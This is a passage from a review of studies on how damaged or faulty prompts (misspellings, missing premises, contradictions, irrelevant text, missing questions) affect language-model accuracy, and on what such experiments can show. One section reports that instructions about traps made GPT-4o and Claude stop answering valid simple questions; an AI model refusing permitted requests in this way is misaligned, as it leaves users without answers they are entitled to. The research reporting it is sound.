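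A low score does not necessarily show a lack of understanding. On one-step puzzles in Swedish, o4-mini scored 0.30, below its 0.51 with invented words, while GPT-4o scored 0.82. o4-mini probably knows Swedish better than it knows invented words, so something else, perhaps the form of its answers, may have lowered its Swedish score. The same could be true of other scores in the study.

McPheat and colleagues also tested GPT-5, which did best on the English puzzles but was still close to guessing at 100 steps. They report results with invented directions only for GPT-4o and o4-mini.

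### Bad grammar and spelling

Poor writing damages a prompt less, since a reader can usually recover the meaning. In *From Canonical to Complex*, Geißler, Bien and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on 33 multiple-choice questions about thermodynamics, then on versions with changes to the clarity, spelling or technical terms. The changes were meant to preserve the physics and the correct option. One severely misspelt question began "Wich proces of ideal gas is charactrised by these changes". GPT-4o got 52% of the original questions right.

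| Damage | Moderate (%) | Severe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear wording and grammar | 40 | 43 |
| Spelling and punctuation | 52 | 41 |
| Everyday words for technical terms | 53 | 49 |

Moderate misspelling had no effect, and even the worst version lowered scores by 12 points, compared with 62 for invented directions in one-step puzzles. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but a plausible reason for the gap is that a misspelling such as "proces" keeps most of the word's form, while an invented word has no familiar form and leaves models with only the context. According to *Word Form Matters* (2025), models recover a word with scrambled letters mainly from its form and much less from its context.

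Geißler and colleagues infer that unclear wording does the most harm because it hides the logical structure of a question. Their evidence is thin. A loss of 12 points on 33 questions amounts to about four questions, and severe damage to clarity did slightly less harm than moderate damage. They ran each version ten times, which averages out the randomness in GPT-4o's answers but not the effect of how a particular question happened to be reworded. Some rewording also changed the meaning of the question, as when one version asked for a "phase of gas behavior" instead of a process, which is different in physics.

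### Missing premises

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, define formally what it means for a problem to lack a premise. Let P be the set of premises, Q the question, and F(P, Q) the set of answers to Q that follow logically from P. Removing a premise P<sub>i</sub> creates a missing-premise problem if

|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P \ {P<sub>i</sub>}, Q)| ≠ 1

Unlike the full problem, the reduced one does not have exactly one answer. In one GSM8K problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints 3 times a week, for a total of 540 metres. If the sprint length were removed, any total would be consistent with the text. An answer of 540 would then suggest that it was recalled from the original problem, and 900 that it was based on an assumed length of 100 metres.

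Fan and colleagues removed a number from each of 582 GSM8K problems and checked by hand that the altered problems could not be solved. They counted a response as a success if the model identified the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing information. GPT-4o graded the responses against this criterion.

| Model | Gap identified (%) | Tokens, intact problem | Tokens, missing premise |
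|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 54.5 | 156 | 103 |
| GPT-4o | 46.9 | 212 | 202 |
| o1 | 55.7 | 348 | 838 |
| o3-mini | 23.7 | 384 | 1,516 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.5 | 1,226 | 3,246 |

The last three are reasoning models, and they wrote two to four times as much when a premise was missing. Fan and colleagues found that such models often noticed early that the premise was missing but did not commit to that judgement. They reread the question, guessed at what the user might have meant and started again. When the whole question was "What is the value of a?", DeepSeek-R1 wrote thousands of tokens before answering 2.

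The researchers conclude that reasoning models lack critical thinking and that ordinary models handle these problems better. The table supports this for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but not for o1, which identified more gaps than any other model. The ordinary models still missed about half of the gaps. All the models did better when the fault was obvious. When a story about cookies ended with the question "How many pencils does she have?", GPT-4o objected 96% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 84%.

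### Problems that contradict themselves

A problem can also have too many conditions. In *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) made small changes to existing problems to produce 1,129 faulty ones. About 12% lack necessary information. The others contain contradictions, false mathematical assumptions, misused units or situations that could not occur. In one original, Zaid earns $6,000, spends two thirds on rent, donates a quarter of the rest and gives his daughter $700, which leaves $800. In the faulty version, he donates three quarters of the rest, which leaves −$200.

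A second model, DeepSeek-V3, graded the responses. It gave full credit for a clear explanation of the fault and half credit for a vague or partial one. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.82 and Grok 3, in its reasoning mode, 0.89. GPT-4o averaged 0.61 and Llama 3.1 8B 0.22. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a specialised mathematics model, solved 89% of the sound problems but scored only 0.27 on the faulty ones. Lack of mathematical skill does not explain the low scores, because they hardly changed when Ma and colleagues counted only problems whose original version the model could solve.

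The scores depend on what counts as a fault. "Zaid is $200 short" is a reasonable reply to the faulty problem, since people do overspend, and a model that answers −$200 has done the arithmetic correctly. Problems like this are less clear-cut than problems that omit a needed number.

This difference may also explain why DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.83 on the faulty GSM8K problems here but identified only 16.5% of the missing premises in the study by Fan and colleagues. A model finds a contradiction or a negative amount of money by working through the problem, so longer reasoning helps to expose these faults. When a number is missing, however, the model can assume a value and continue without encountering an error. The two studies also used different judges and criteria, and nobody has tested how much each difference matters.

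Models can often recognize faults that they don't point out in their answers. Most of the general and reasoning models identified an isolated phrase such as "there are 2.5 people" as nonsensical. Ma and colleagues therefore tried to get the models to point out such faults, either by adding a sentence such as "Please solve these problems with criticism" to the prompt or by training them on faulty problems with good responses. They tested the trained models on separate problems, so the rows are not directly comparable.

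| Model and remedy | Score on faulty problems, before and after (%) | Accuracy on sound problems, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, critical prompt | 43.6 → 66.9 | 88.4 → 87.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, critical prompt | 63.1 → 69.5 | 92.0 → 89.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, further training | 41.1 → 49.0 | 80.3 → 79.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, further training | 34.9 → 46.3 | 70.9 → 67.6 |

One added sentence improved the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model by 23 points, about three times as much as further training did. This suggests that the model had been treating every problem as solvable by default, much as Codex had treated every number as relevant until the prompt allowed it to ignore some. Across the four rows, accuracy on sound problems fell by anywhere from less than half a point to just over 3 points. Whether the gain justifies that loss depends on how many faulty problems a user expects.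 For Qwen2.5-7B with the critical prompt, the gain would outweigh the loss if more than about 6% of problems were faulty and both kinds of error mattered equally.

### Responses that do not stop

*DNR Bench* (Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) focuses on wasted effort. The name stands for "Don't Reason", and its 150 prompts call for a short reply. In one, a recipe needs 200 mL of milk. The batter takes 60%, and the rest "is split equally between frosting and glaze, but the frosting uses 70 mL". An equal split of the remaining 80 mL would give the frosting 40 mL. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions identified the conflict almost at once, then generated more than 29,000 tokens trying to resolve it. When instructed to avoid such traps, it answered correctly within 2,760 tokens.

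Without instructions, the reasoning models wrote up to 70 times as many tokens as GPT-4o. With instructions, they wrote 2 to 20 times as many. The figure of 70 is not typical of faulty problems, because Bamgbose and colleagues tested their first prompts on several models and used the ones that led to failures and long responses as patterns for the rest. Fan and colleagues removed numbers from problems without selecting for length, and found that responses became two to four times as long.

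The next table shows the percentage of correct responses within 1,000 tokens, first without and then with instructions on how to handle such prompts. In the last column, each prompt is a long remark about something difficult followed by a simple question, such as how things are going. The model should answer only the question.

| Model | Faulty maths | Unanswerable question | Simple question after a long remark |
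|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 → 68 | 42 → 98 | 84 → 8 |
| Claude 3.7, thinking mode | 0 → 4 | 12 → 82 | 80 → 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 → 76 | 0 → 20 | 4 → 4 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 0 → 0 | 0 → 2 | 8 → 0 |

The 1,000-token limit explains many of the zeros, since a model that recognises the fault after that point gets no credit. When given instructions and no token limit, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did better on average than GPT-4o. The low scores therefore show that these models were slow to stop, but are weaker evidence of whether they could recognise the fault.

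The instructions also caused a serious problem by making some models reject valid prompts. After being told how to deal with unanswerable or missing questions, GPT-4o and Claude stopped answering the simple question at the end of a long remark, which they had mostly answered before. The critical prompt in the study by Ma and colleagues did far less harm, perhaps because it only asked for criticism and did not describe any particular trap.

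The problem persisted in later models with adjustable or self-regulated effort. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 64% of the faulty maths prompts right but only 22% of the unanswerable ones, and used about ten times as many tokens as GPT-4o. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B scored below 25% in both categories at every effort setting. Colleagues of the researchers did better, averaging 82% on a sample of 25 prompts, but they too did worst on the maths. None of the studies of faulty problems covers the leading models of 2026.

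### Answering without the question

The extreme case of a missing premise is a missing question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models only the answer options of multiple-choice questions. The 5 to 25 demonstrations also contained only the options and the correct letter. With four options, random guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and data set, accuracy was significantly higher than a model could reach by always choosing the most common correct letter. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, for LLaMA 2 70B on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most likely continuation of a passage. The model chose correctly 58.5% of the time without seeing the passage.

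Balepur and colleagues tested the obvious explanation, memorisation, by giving models each question with the options hidden, or with all four options identical, and asking for the correct letter. Only a model that had memorised the item could do well, and scores were rarely above the baseline, so exact memorisation is unlikely. The test does not rule out that a model had seen the same questions with the options in another order.

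Another possibility is that some options look right on their own, for instance because true statements tend to have a certain style. To test this, the researchers had the models judge each option separately as true or false. If a model called n options true and the correct one was among them, it scored 1/n, the chance of picking the right one from that group. It scored 0 if it accepted only wrong options, and 0.25 if it rejected all four. On ARC and MMLU, two sets of knowledge questions, these scores were lower than when the model saw all the options together, so the models must have gained something from comparing them. For example, if three options are odd numbers and one is even, the even one stands out.

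A model can also guess the question from the options. Balepur and colleagues asked the models to write a likely question and then answer it, and this worked about as well as choosing an option directly. They examined 43 cases in which LLaMA 2 had picked the correct option on ARC after writing a question that one of the options could answer. In 42% of these cases, the question had the same meaning as the original. Inferring the question takes some skill, so a model that answers correctly without seeing it is not always relying on a crude cue.

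Above-chance scores show that the benchmark can be partly solved without the ability it is supposed to measure. On HellaSwag, this is probably because people wrote the correct endings and a model wrote the wrong ones, so a model that can tell the two styles apart can choose correctly without common sense. LLaMA 2 70B scores 58.5% on that test without the passage, so a score of 60% with it would be barely better, even though it is far above the 25% expected from guessing. But subtracting 58.5 from the score with the passage does not show how much the model understood, because the model may read the passage and use it to work out answers it could otherwise have guessed.

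## What a fall in accuracy, or its absence, can establish

Many experiments with damaged prompts do not fully support either of the conclusions researchers tend to draw from them. If accuracy falls, researchers tend to conclude that the model relies on surface cues. If accuracy holds up, they tend to conclude that the model did not use the damaged content, but a model that can pick the right ending without the passage may still use the passage when it is there.

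### Right answers from damaged prompts

The argument from an unchanged score has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Solving the problem requires a certain piece of content.
2. The researcher removed or spoiled that content.
3. The model still answered correctly.
4. Therefore, the model did not use that content.

Premise 1 is false for demonstrations. A model can solve the cafeteria problem (23 − 20 + 6 = 9) without any demonstration, so a correct answer after a nonsensical demonstration about Roger's tennis balls shows only that the model did not need a sound one. The premise holds when the problem itself is missing a necessary fact, such as the starting number of apples.

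Premise 2 can fail because the content may still be recoverable from the damaged prompt. In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025) deleted the last sentence of GSM8K problems, which usually contains the question. The 13 models they tested still gave the expected answer 20% to 37% of the time, and the researchers took this as a sign of memorisation or pattern matching. In their example, Josh buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150%. Anyone used to school problems would guess that the missing question is about his profit. Changing the prices as well would be more informative, because a model that works out the profit would give a new answer, while one that remembers the problem would give the old one.

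Even when all three premises hold, the conclusion applies only to the damaged prompt. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) examined natural language inference problems that a model could label correctly without seeing the context. The researchers edited the context so that the right label changed, then tested models trained on the full input. These models used the context, even when strong cues in the rest of the text favored the original label.

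A prompt with a piece missing is also unlike most of a model's training text. According to *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), a model that gives the same answer to the full and the partial input may have ignored the missing part, or it may be behaving oddly because the input is unusual. Replacing the content is safer than deleting it. If the cafeteria starts with 30 apples instead of 23, a model that uses the starting number should answer 16.

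A low score on partial input also does not prove that the model reasons soundly from the whole input. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) gives examples from a dataset of sentence pairs. In these examples, a child smiles at a camera in the first sentence and a child is crying in the second, so the right label is "contradiction". A model could learn to give that label whenever "camera" appears with "crying". Such a model would only be matching two words, but removing the first sentence would still lower its accuracy.

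### Other explanations for a fall

The converse argument starts from a change that should not affect the solution. Accuracy falls, so the model must have been relying on surface cues. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) defends a weaker claim, that a model whose accuracy drops on equivalent problems lacks robustness. That is reasonable if the problems really are equivalent. The stronger claim about surface cues has several rivals:

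- The model may imitate the damage, as text-davinci-002 did when it wrote about cats and dogs after irrelevant demonstrations.
- The damage may change the task. Chatziveroglou and colleagues noticed that pointless instructions and extra details sometimes led models to write out their steps, which the original prompt had not asked for. In one case the original answer was just "11", while the new one began with Walt feeling fresh on Monday and walking 4 miles. A change like this can also raise accuracy and hide some of the harm.
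- The new text may be ambiguous, like the question about the price of loaves "if we plan to donate" some of them.
- The prompt may simply be too long for the model to handle well.
- The scoring software may reject a correct answer because of its form, or the answer may come after the output limit.

The table shows what each result supports if the researcher has ruled out chance and scoring errors.

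| Part damaged | Outcome | What follows | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | No fall | The model could do the task without the damaged content | It cannot learn from demonstrations |
| Demonstration | Fall | The damage removed something useful or misled the model | The model learns how to reason from sound demonstrations |
| Instruction, made irrelevant | No fall | The rest of the prompt made the task clear enough | The model ignores what instructions mean |
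| Problem, irrelevant text added | No fall | The model coped with this kind of addition | It would cope with a misleading one |
| Problem, irrelevant text added | Larger fall than with neutral filler | The content of the addition affected the solution | The model solves intact problems by surface cues |
| Problem, necessary fact deleted | Original answer more often than by chance | The model had another source for the answer | It ignores the fact when the fact is present |
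| Problem, necessary fact deleted | Original answer disappears | The model needed the fact | It reasoned soundly from the fact |

### Neutral filler and other baselines

A researcher can separate the effect of length from the effect of content by adding neutral text of the same length. Suppose a model solves 90% of the intact problems, 88% with a neutral sentence added, and 70% with an equally long sentence that contains an irrelevant number. The extra text accounts for 2 points of the 20-point loss and the number for the other 18, provided that the two sentences differ in nothing else.

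Sun and colleagues ran a version of this comparison. They inserted either a sentence without numbers, such as "He keeps running to exercise", or one with a number, such as "He runs 60 meters each sprint". The table gives GSM8K accuracy in per cent for four of their models.

| Model | Intact | Sentence without a number | Sentence with a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.4 | 97.0 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 94.1 | 94.0 | 84.5 |
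| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 88.9 | 84.8 | 77.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63.5 | 55.4 | 47.5 |

Almost all of Qwen2.5-Math's loss in accuracy occurred only when the added sentence contained a number, while about half of Gemma's 16-point loss occurred even without one. But the sentences with numbers also looked more like part of a word problem, because they came from other GSM8K problems, while those without numbers came from a list of 20 general statements. Qu and Gomes avoided this difficulty by putting the same number into a neutral sentence and a misleading one.

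Comparing two kinds of damage to a prompt also requires changes of equal strength. If irrelevance lowers accuracy more than incoherence does, the reason may be that the researcher changed more of the text. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) measures how strong each change to a question or a chain of thought is, and compares only changes of equal strength. The measure has to suit the purpose. Swapping "doctor" and "president" in a sentence about one advising the other changes few characters but reverses who advised whom.

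Experiments with damaged rationales should compare accuracy against answer-only prompting, which is the baseline for calculating what share of the gain from intact rationales remains, and against a prompt with no demonstrations.

### Sampling error

A score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n independent questions, the standard error of the score is

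√(p(1 − p)/n)

About 95% of scores lie within two standard errors of the true accuracy. The table applies this to the invented example, using the two test sizes from Wang, Min and colleagues (125 questions for Bamboogle and 800 for GSM8K). The margins for the two losses assume that each prompt was tested on its own random sample of questions.

| Quantity | 125 questions | 800 questions |
|---|---|---|
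| Score on intact problems | 90% ± 5 | 90% ± 2 |
| Loss from neutral filler | 2 points ± 8 | 2 points ± 3 |
| Further loss from the number | 18 points ± 10 | 18 points ± 4 |

The loss in accuracy from the number is clear with either test, but its size is very uncertain with 125 questions. The loss from filler could be zero even with 800 questions.

Researchers can do better by giving the model the same questions with and without filler and counting the answers that change. Suppose that filler lowers the score by 2 points on 800 questions, a net loss of 16 right answers. If the model lost 20 right answers and gained 4, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 600 tries, assuming that each change was equally likely to go either way. If it lost 60 and gained 44, the chance would be about one in seven. The score falls by the same amount in both cases, but only the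 first is good evidence that filler does harm.

*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) made such a paired comparison with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1,000 problems with altered names or numbers. When the model reasoned in words, its accuracy dropped by 1.3 percentage points, and 1.8% of problems went from right to wrong. If both figures refer to all 1,000 problems, the model lost 18 right answers and gained 5. Chance would produce a split this uneven about once in a hundred tries if the problems were independent. It would probably do so more often here, because the problems come from only 100 templates and are not fully independent. The differences between reasoning in words and two methods based on writing code were not statistically significant.

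Testing more questions does not help if the damage to the prompt is itself unusual. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ-32B lost accuracy in most categories of puzzle when one irrelevant sentence was added, but gained 2.7 points on puzzles about family relationships. The researchers suggest that the sentence disrupted a brittle shortcut and forced the model to reason better. Chance, or something particular to the sentences they added, is a simpler explanation. Testing several random versions of the damage would show how much the result varies. The researcher should report the average result across versions, because the best or worst version is as unrepresentative as an off-topic prompt selected from 96 candidates.

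### Scoring the steps

Measuring only final answers can miss harm to the reasoning steps. In the GSM-DC experiments by Yang and colleagues, irrelevant quantities lowered step accuracy more than answer accuracy. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, searched for cases in which the answer stayed right but the reasoning went wrong. They inserted random tokens into a question, then replaced some of them with tokens chosen to disturb the reasoning but not the answer. A second language model judged whether the reasoning was still correct.

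Llama 3 8B still gave the right answer with sound reasoning on 39% of the GSM8K problems it had solved before the change. On another 15%, it gave the right answer but the judge rejected its reasoning. A test that checked only answers would have counted both groups as successes, 54% in all. Random insertions without the search produced right answers with faulty reasoning in 10% of cases, so the search raised that share by only about 5 points.

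These figures do not measure how often ordinary chains of thought go wrong. Jiang and colleagues made the models answer before explaining, so the explanation could not have produced the answer. Llama 3 8B also solved only 16% of the intact problems when it had to answer first. Some of the inserted text was itself misleading. In a problem about three children's balloons, "amps-bal" appeared directly before "and Jessica has 2 blue balloons", and a small DeepSeek model treated "amps-bal" as a fourth child with 2 balloons.

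### People and models with the same text

The claim that a damaged prompt exposes a lack of understanding often rests on the assumption that people would react differently. Webson and Pavlick assumed that people would do worse with an irrelevant instruction than with a proper one. Webson, Loo and colleagues tested this assumption with paid participants in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023). Each person saw the one test question first, so that earlier questions could not give away the task.

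When the instruction was an irrelevant remark about Middle English, people still judged correctly 79% of the time whether one sentence implied another. T0++ and Flan-T5 scored 83%, GPT-4 75% and GPT-3.5 67%. People apparently treated implication as the natural question to ask about two sentences. The models' success with irrelevant instructions is therefore not evidence that they understand instructions less well than people do.

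People and most models did respond differently to misleading instructions. The test used sentence pairs for which the misleading question and the question about implication had opposite answers. For instance, "A female rabbit is called a buck" shares many words with a passage about rabbits, but the passage does not imply it. People usually answered the question they were given. T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to answer the question about implication instead. GPT-4 behaved more like people, though its results varied a lot between instructions.

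People's behaviour also depends on how long the test lasts. In a small pilot, participants judged whether each of 32 sentences was grammatical, without feedback. All 32 were, and some participants began to wonder whether "grammatical" also meant that the statement had to be true. Someone who reinterprets a strange instruction in this way still understands it.

Computer programs allow a clean comparison because a researcher can run the altered version and check that it still does the same thing as the original. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) used 20 short functions from an earlier study in which 50 computer science students had predicted each function's output. The altered versions had meaningless names, misleading names, a rearranged order of execution, or both meaningless names and a rearranged order. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

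| | Original | Meaningless names | Misleading names | Rearranged | Meaningless and rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40 | 39 | 38 | 34 | 31 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 64 | 64 | 52 | 57 | 56 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 45 | 44 | 34 | 38 | 33 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Rearranging the code made it harder for the students and for both of the stronger models, so a fall in accuracy on that version is weak evidence of a weakness specific to models. Misleading names lowered the two models' scores by 11 or 12 points and the students' by only 2, which is better evidence that the models depend on names. These drops are easier to compare between students and models than the scores themselves, because the models' scores are averages over many prompts, some designed to make the task harder. Even the drops are rough estimates, since there were only 20 functions.

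Qwen3 0.6B gave almost no right answers to begin with, so its accuracy could hardly fall and it looks perfectly robust. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) also warns against treating a model as robust when its score starts low and then stays level or rises.

People and models can also make the same error. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios. Both groups answered correctly that soup on a stove gets warmer when Ali turns the stove on, but often failed when the soup was on the table, where it should get colder. People averaged 71% accuracy, below DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%). Carelessness does not explain people's mistakes well, because a second group of people tended to repeat the same errors when they saw a question again.

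Studdiford and Lupyan point out that inconsistent answers alone do not prove pattern matching, since a person or model may have an abstract ability but not always apply it. They therefore altered the activity of individual neurons in models. The models' resemblance to people depended more on neurons that responded to a scenario's particular content than on those that responded to its structure. They conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. Finding that people make the same error thus rebuts the argument that models cannot reason because they make mistakes people would not, but it does not show how either reasons.

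### Checking that the damaged problem is still valid

Automatic editing produces many damaged prompts with little effort, but some of them no longer have the intended answer. In *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model rewrite questions about a source text until another model made claims that the text did not support. An expert checked 50 of the rewritten questions. The source still contained the answer to 43, but only 35 of those asked for nothing beyond it. Searching for failures makes this problem worse, because unfair questions easily cause them. Of 219 questions that passed stricter automatic checks, 89 still led to unsupported claims, so unfair questions do not explain all the failures.

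In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) built the check into the test. The study used a language model to alter the 100 GSM8K problems behind GSM-Symbolic at five levels of severity, producing 5,673 versions. The changes were of seven kinds: rewording, poor input quality (such as misspellings), changed formatting, irrelevant sentences, extra on-topic text, conflicting instructions, and changes that made the problem unanswerable.

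A version entered the test only if it passed the checks for its family. Answerable problems had to keep their original numbers. For four families, including poor input quality and irrelevant sentences, a language model also had to confirm that the new text implied the original. Another check confirmed that the added sentences were irrelevant. Problems meant to be unanswerable had to be so. Golsefid admitted 4,473 versions, or 79%, and classified most of them by how much the text had changed, regardless of the generator's target level.

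The main measure, stability, gives more weight to answers on heavily altered problems:

stability = Σ(c<sub>i</sub> × s<sub>i</sub>) / Σs<sub>i</sub>

For an answerable problem i, c<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and s<sub>i</sub> is the fraction of the text that changed. Suppose a model solves two problems with changes of 0.1 and 0.2 but fails one with a change of 0.7. Its accuracy is 67%, but its stability is 0.3/1.0, or 30%. The table gives the accuracy on intact problems and the stability for four families, both as percentages.

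| Model | Intact | Poor input quality | Irrelevant sentences | Extra on-topic text | Conflicting instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0 | 98.9 | 96.6 | 99.0 | 87.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3 | 93.5 | 94.7 | 93.4 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.3 | 85.3 | 68.3 | 64.8 | 69.2 |
| Phi4-mini | 72.3 | 47.2 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 56.1 |

Poor input quality barely affected the two strongest models but lowered Phi4-mini's accuracy by 25 points. Irrelevant sentences reduced GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 21 points but did not reduce Phi4-mini's. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell even more when the extra text was on-topic, so the drop may come from longer problems in general rather than from irrelevance. Scoring could also have contributed, because the software took the last number in any output that did not contain an answer in the requested form.

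Golsefid acknowledges that the language models used as judges in the checks may be biased or mistaken and that people should review a sample. The admitted versions come from only 100 problems, so the 605 with irrelevant sentences give less information than 605 separate problems would.

The study also shows why researchers should not average over every kind of damage. Overall accuracy falls steeply at the fifth level, to 65% for o4-mini, for example, but that level includes all the problems with an impossible premise. A model should object to those problems, and three of the four models did so only 7% to 8% of the time. The five "levels" of unanswerable problems are five different faults, so the steep fall does not measure the effect of more severe damage.

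### Robustness to other kinds of damage

A model's robustness to one kind of flawed prompt is not a reliable guide to its robustness to another. In Golsefid's results, GPT-4o-mini did far better than Phi4-mini with poor input quality but slightly worse with irrelevant sentences. o4-mini was almost unaffected by both, yet it lost 11 points with conflicting instructions. General ability evidently helps, since the two models with the highest scores on intact problems did best on every family of answerable problems in the table.

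*Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) found a similar difference between irrelevant and misleading text added to science questions. One or two irrelevant snippets hardly changed accuracy, whether the models' reasoning mode was on or off. One misleading snippet lowered it markedly, and two lowered it further. Passing a test with irrelevant text is therefore weak evidence that a model can still answer correctly when the added text suggests a wrong answer.

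Models with similar averages can also fail on different questions. Lee and colleagues gave the same 200 rewritten questions to five models, and each model made severe unsupported claims on between 107 and 114 of them. The correlations between any two models' scores on individual questions were only 0.04 to 0.19, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation. All five models failed severely on just 20 questions, compared with about 11 expected if their failures were unrelated. Some of the disagreement may come from random variation in the answers or in the judge's scores, but the average does not identify which questions a particular model will fail on.

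### Scores near the ceiling

Damage to a prompt lowers accuracy only when it turns a right answer into a wrong one. It may make an easy problem harder for a model without causing an error, so two models that both score 97% can differ in how much more damage they could tolerate. This limitation affects most of the recent tests on school arithmetic. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) reports that the newest models it tested, including GPT-5, solved ordinary word problems almost perfectly.

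A near-perfect score may also come from remembered solutions. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), the best of the 11 models tested solved almost all of the familiar puzzles but did much worse on slightly altered versions, often because they repeated the reasoning for the original puzzle.

When a model already answers nearly every problem correctly, a small fall in accuracy can mean a large relative increase in errors. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, adding twice as many sentences with numbers as the problem originally had lowered o3's GSM8K score from 97.4% to 93.9%. This 3.5-point fall more than doubled the share of wrong answers, from 2.6% to 6.1%. On AIME25, a set of difficult competition problems, the same treatment lowered o3's score by 8 points, from 88.7% to 80.7%. Harder problems can make a loss of accuracy easier to see, but sets of them are often small. AIME25 has only 30 problems,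 so the 8-point loss is much less certain than the loss on GSM8K.
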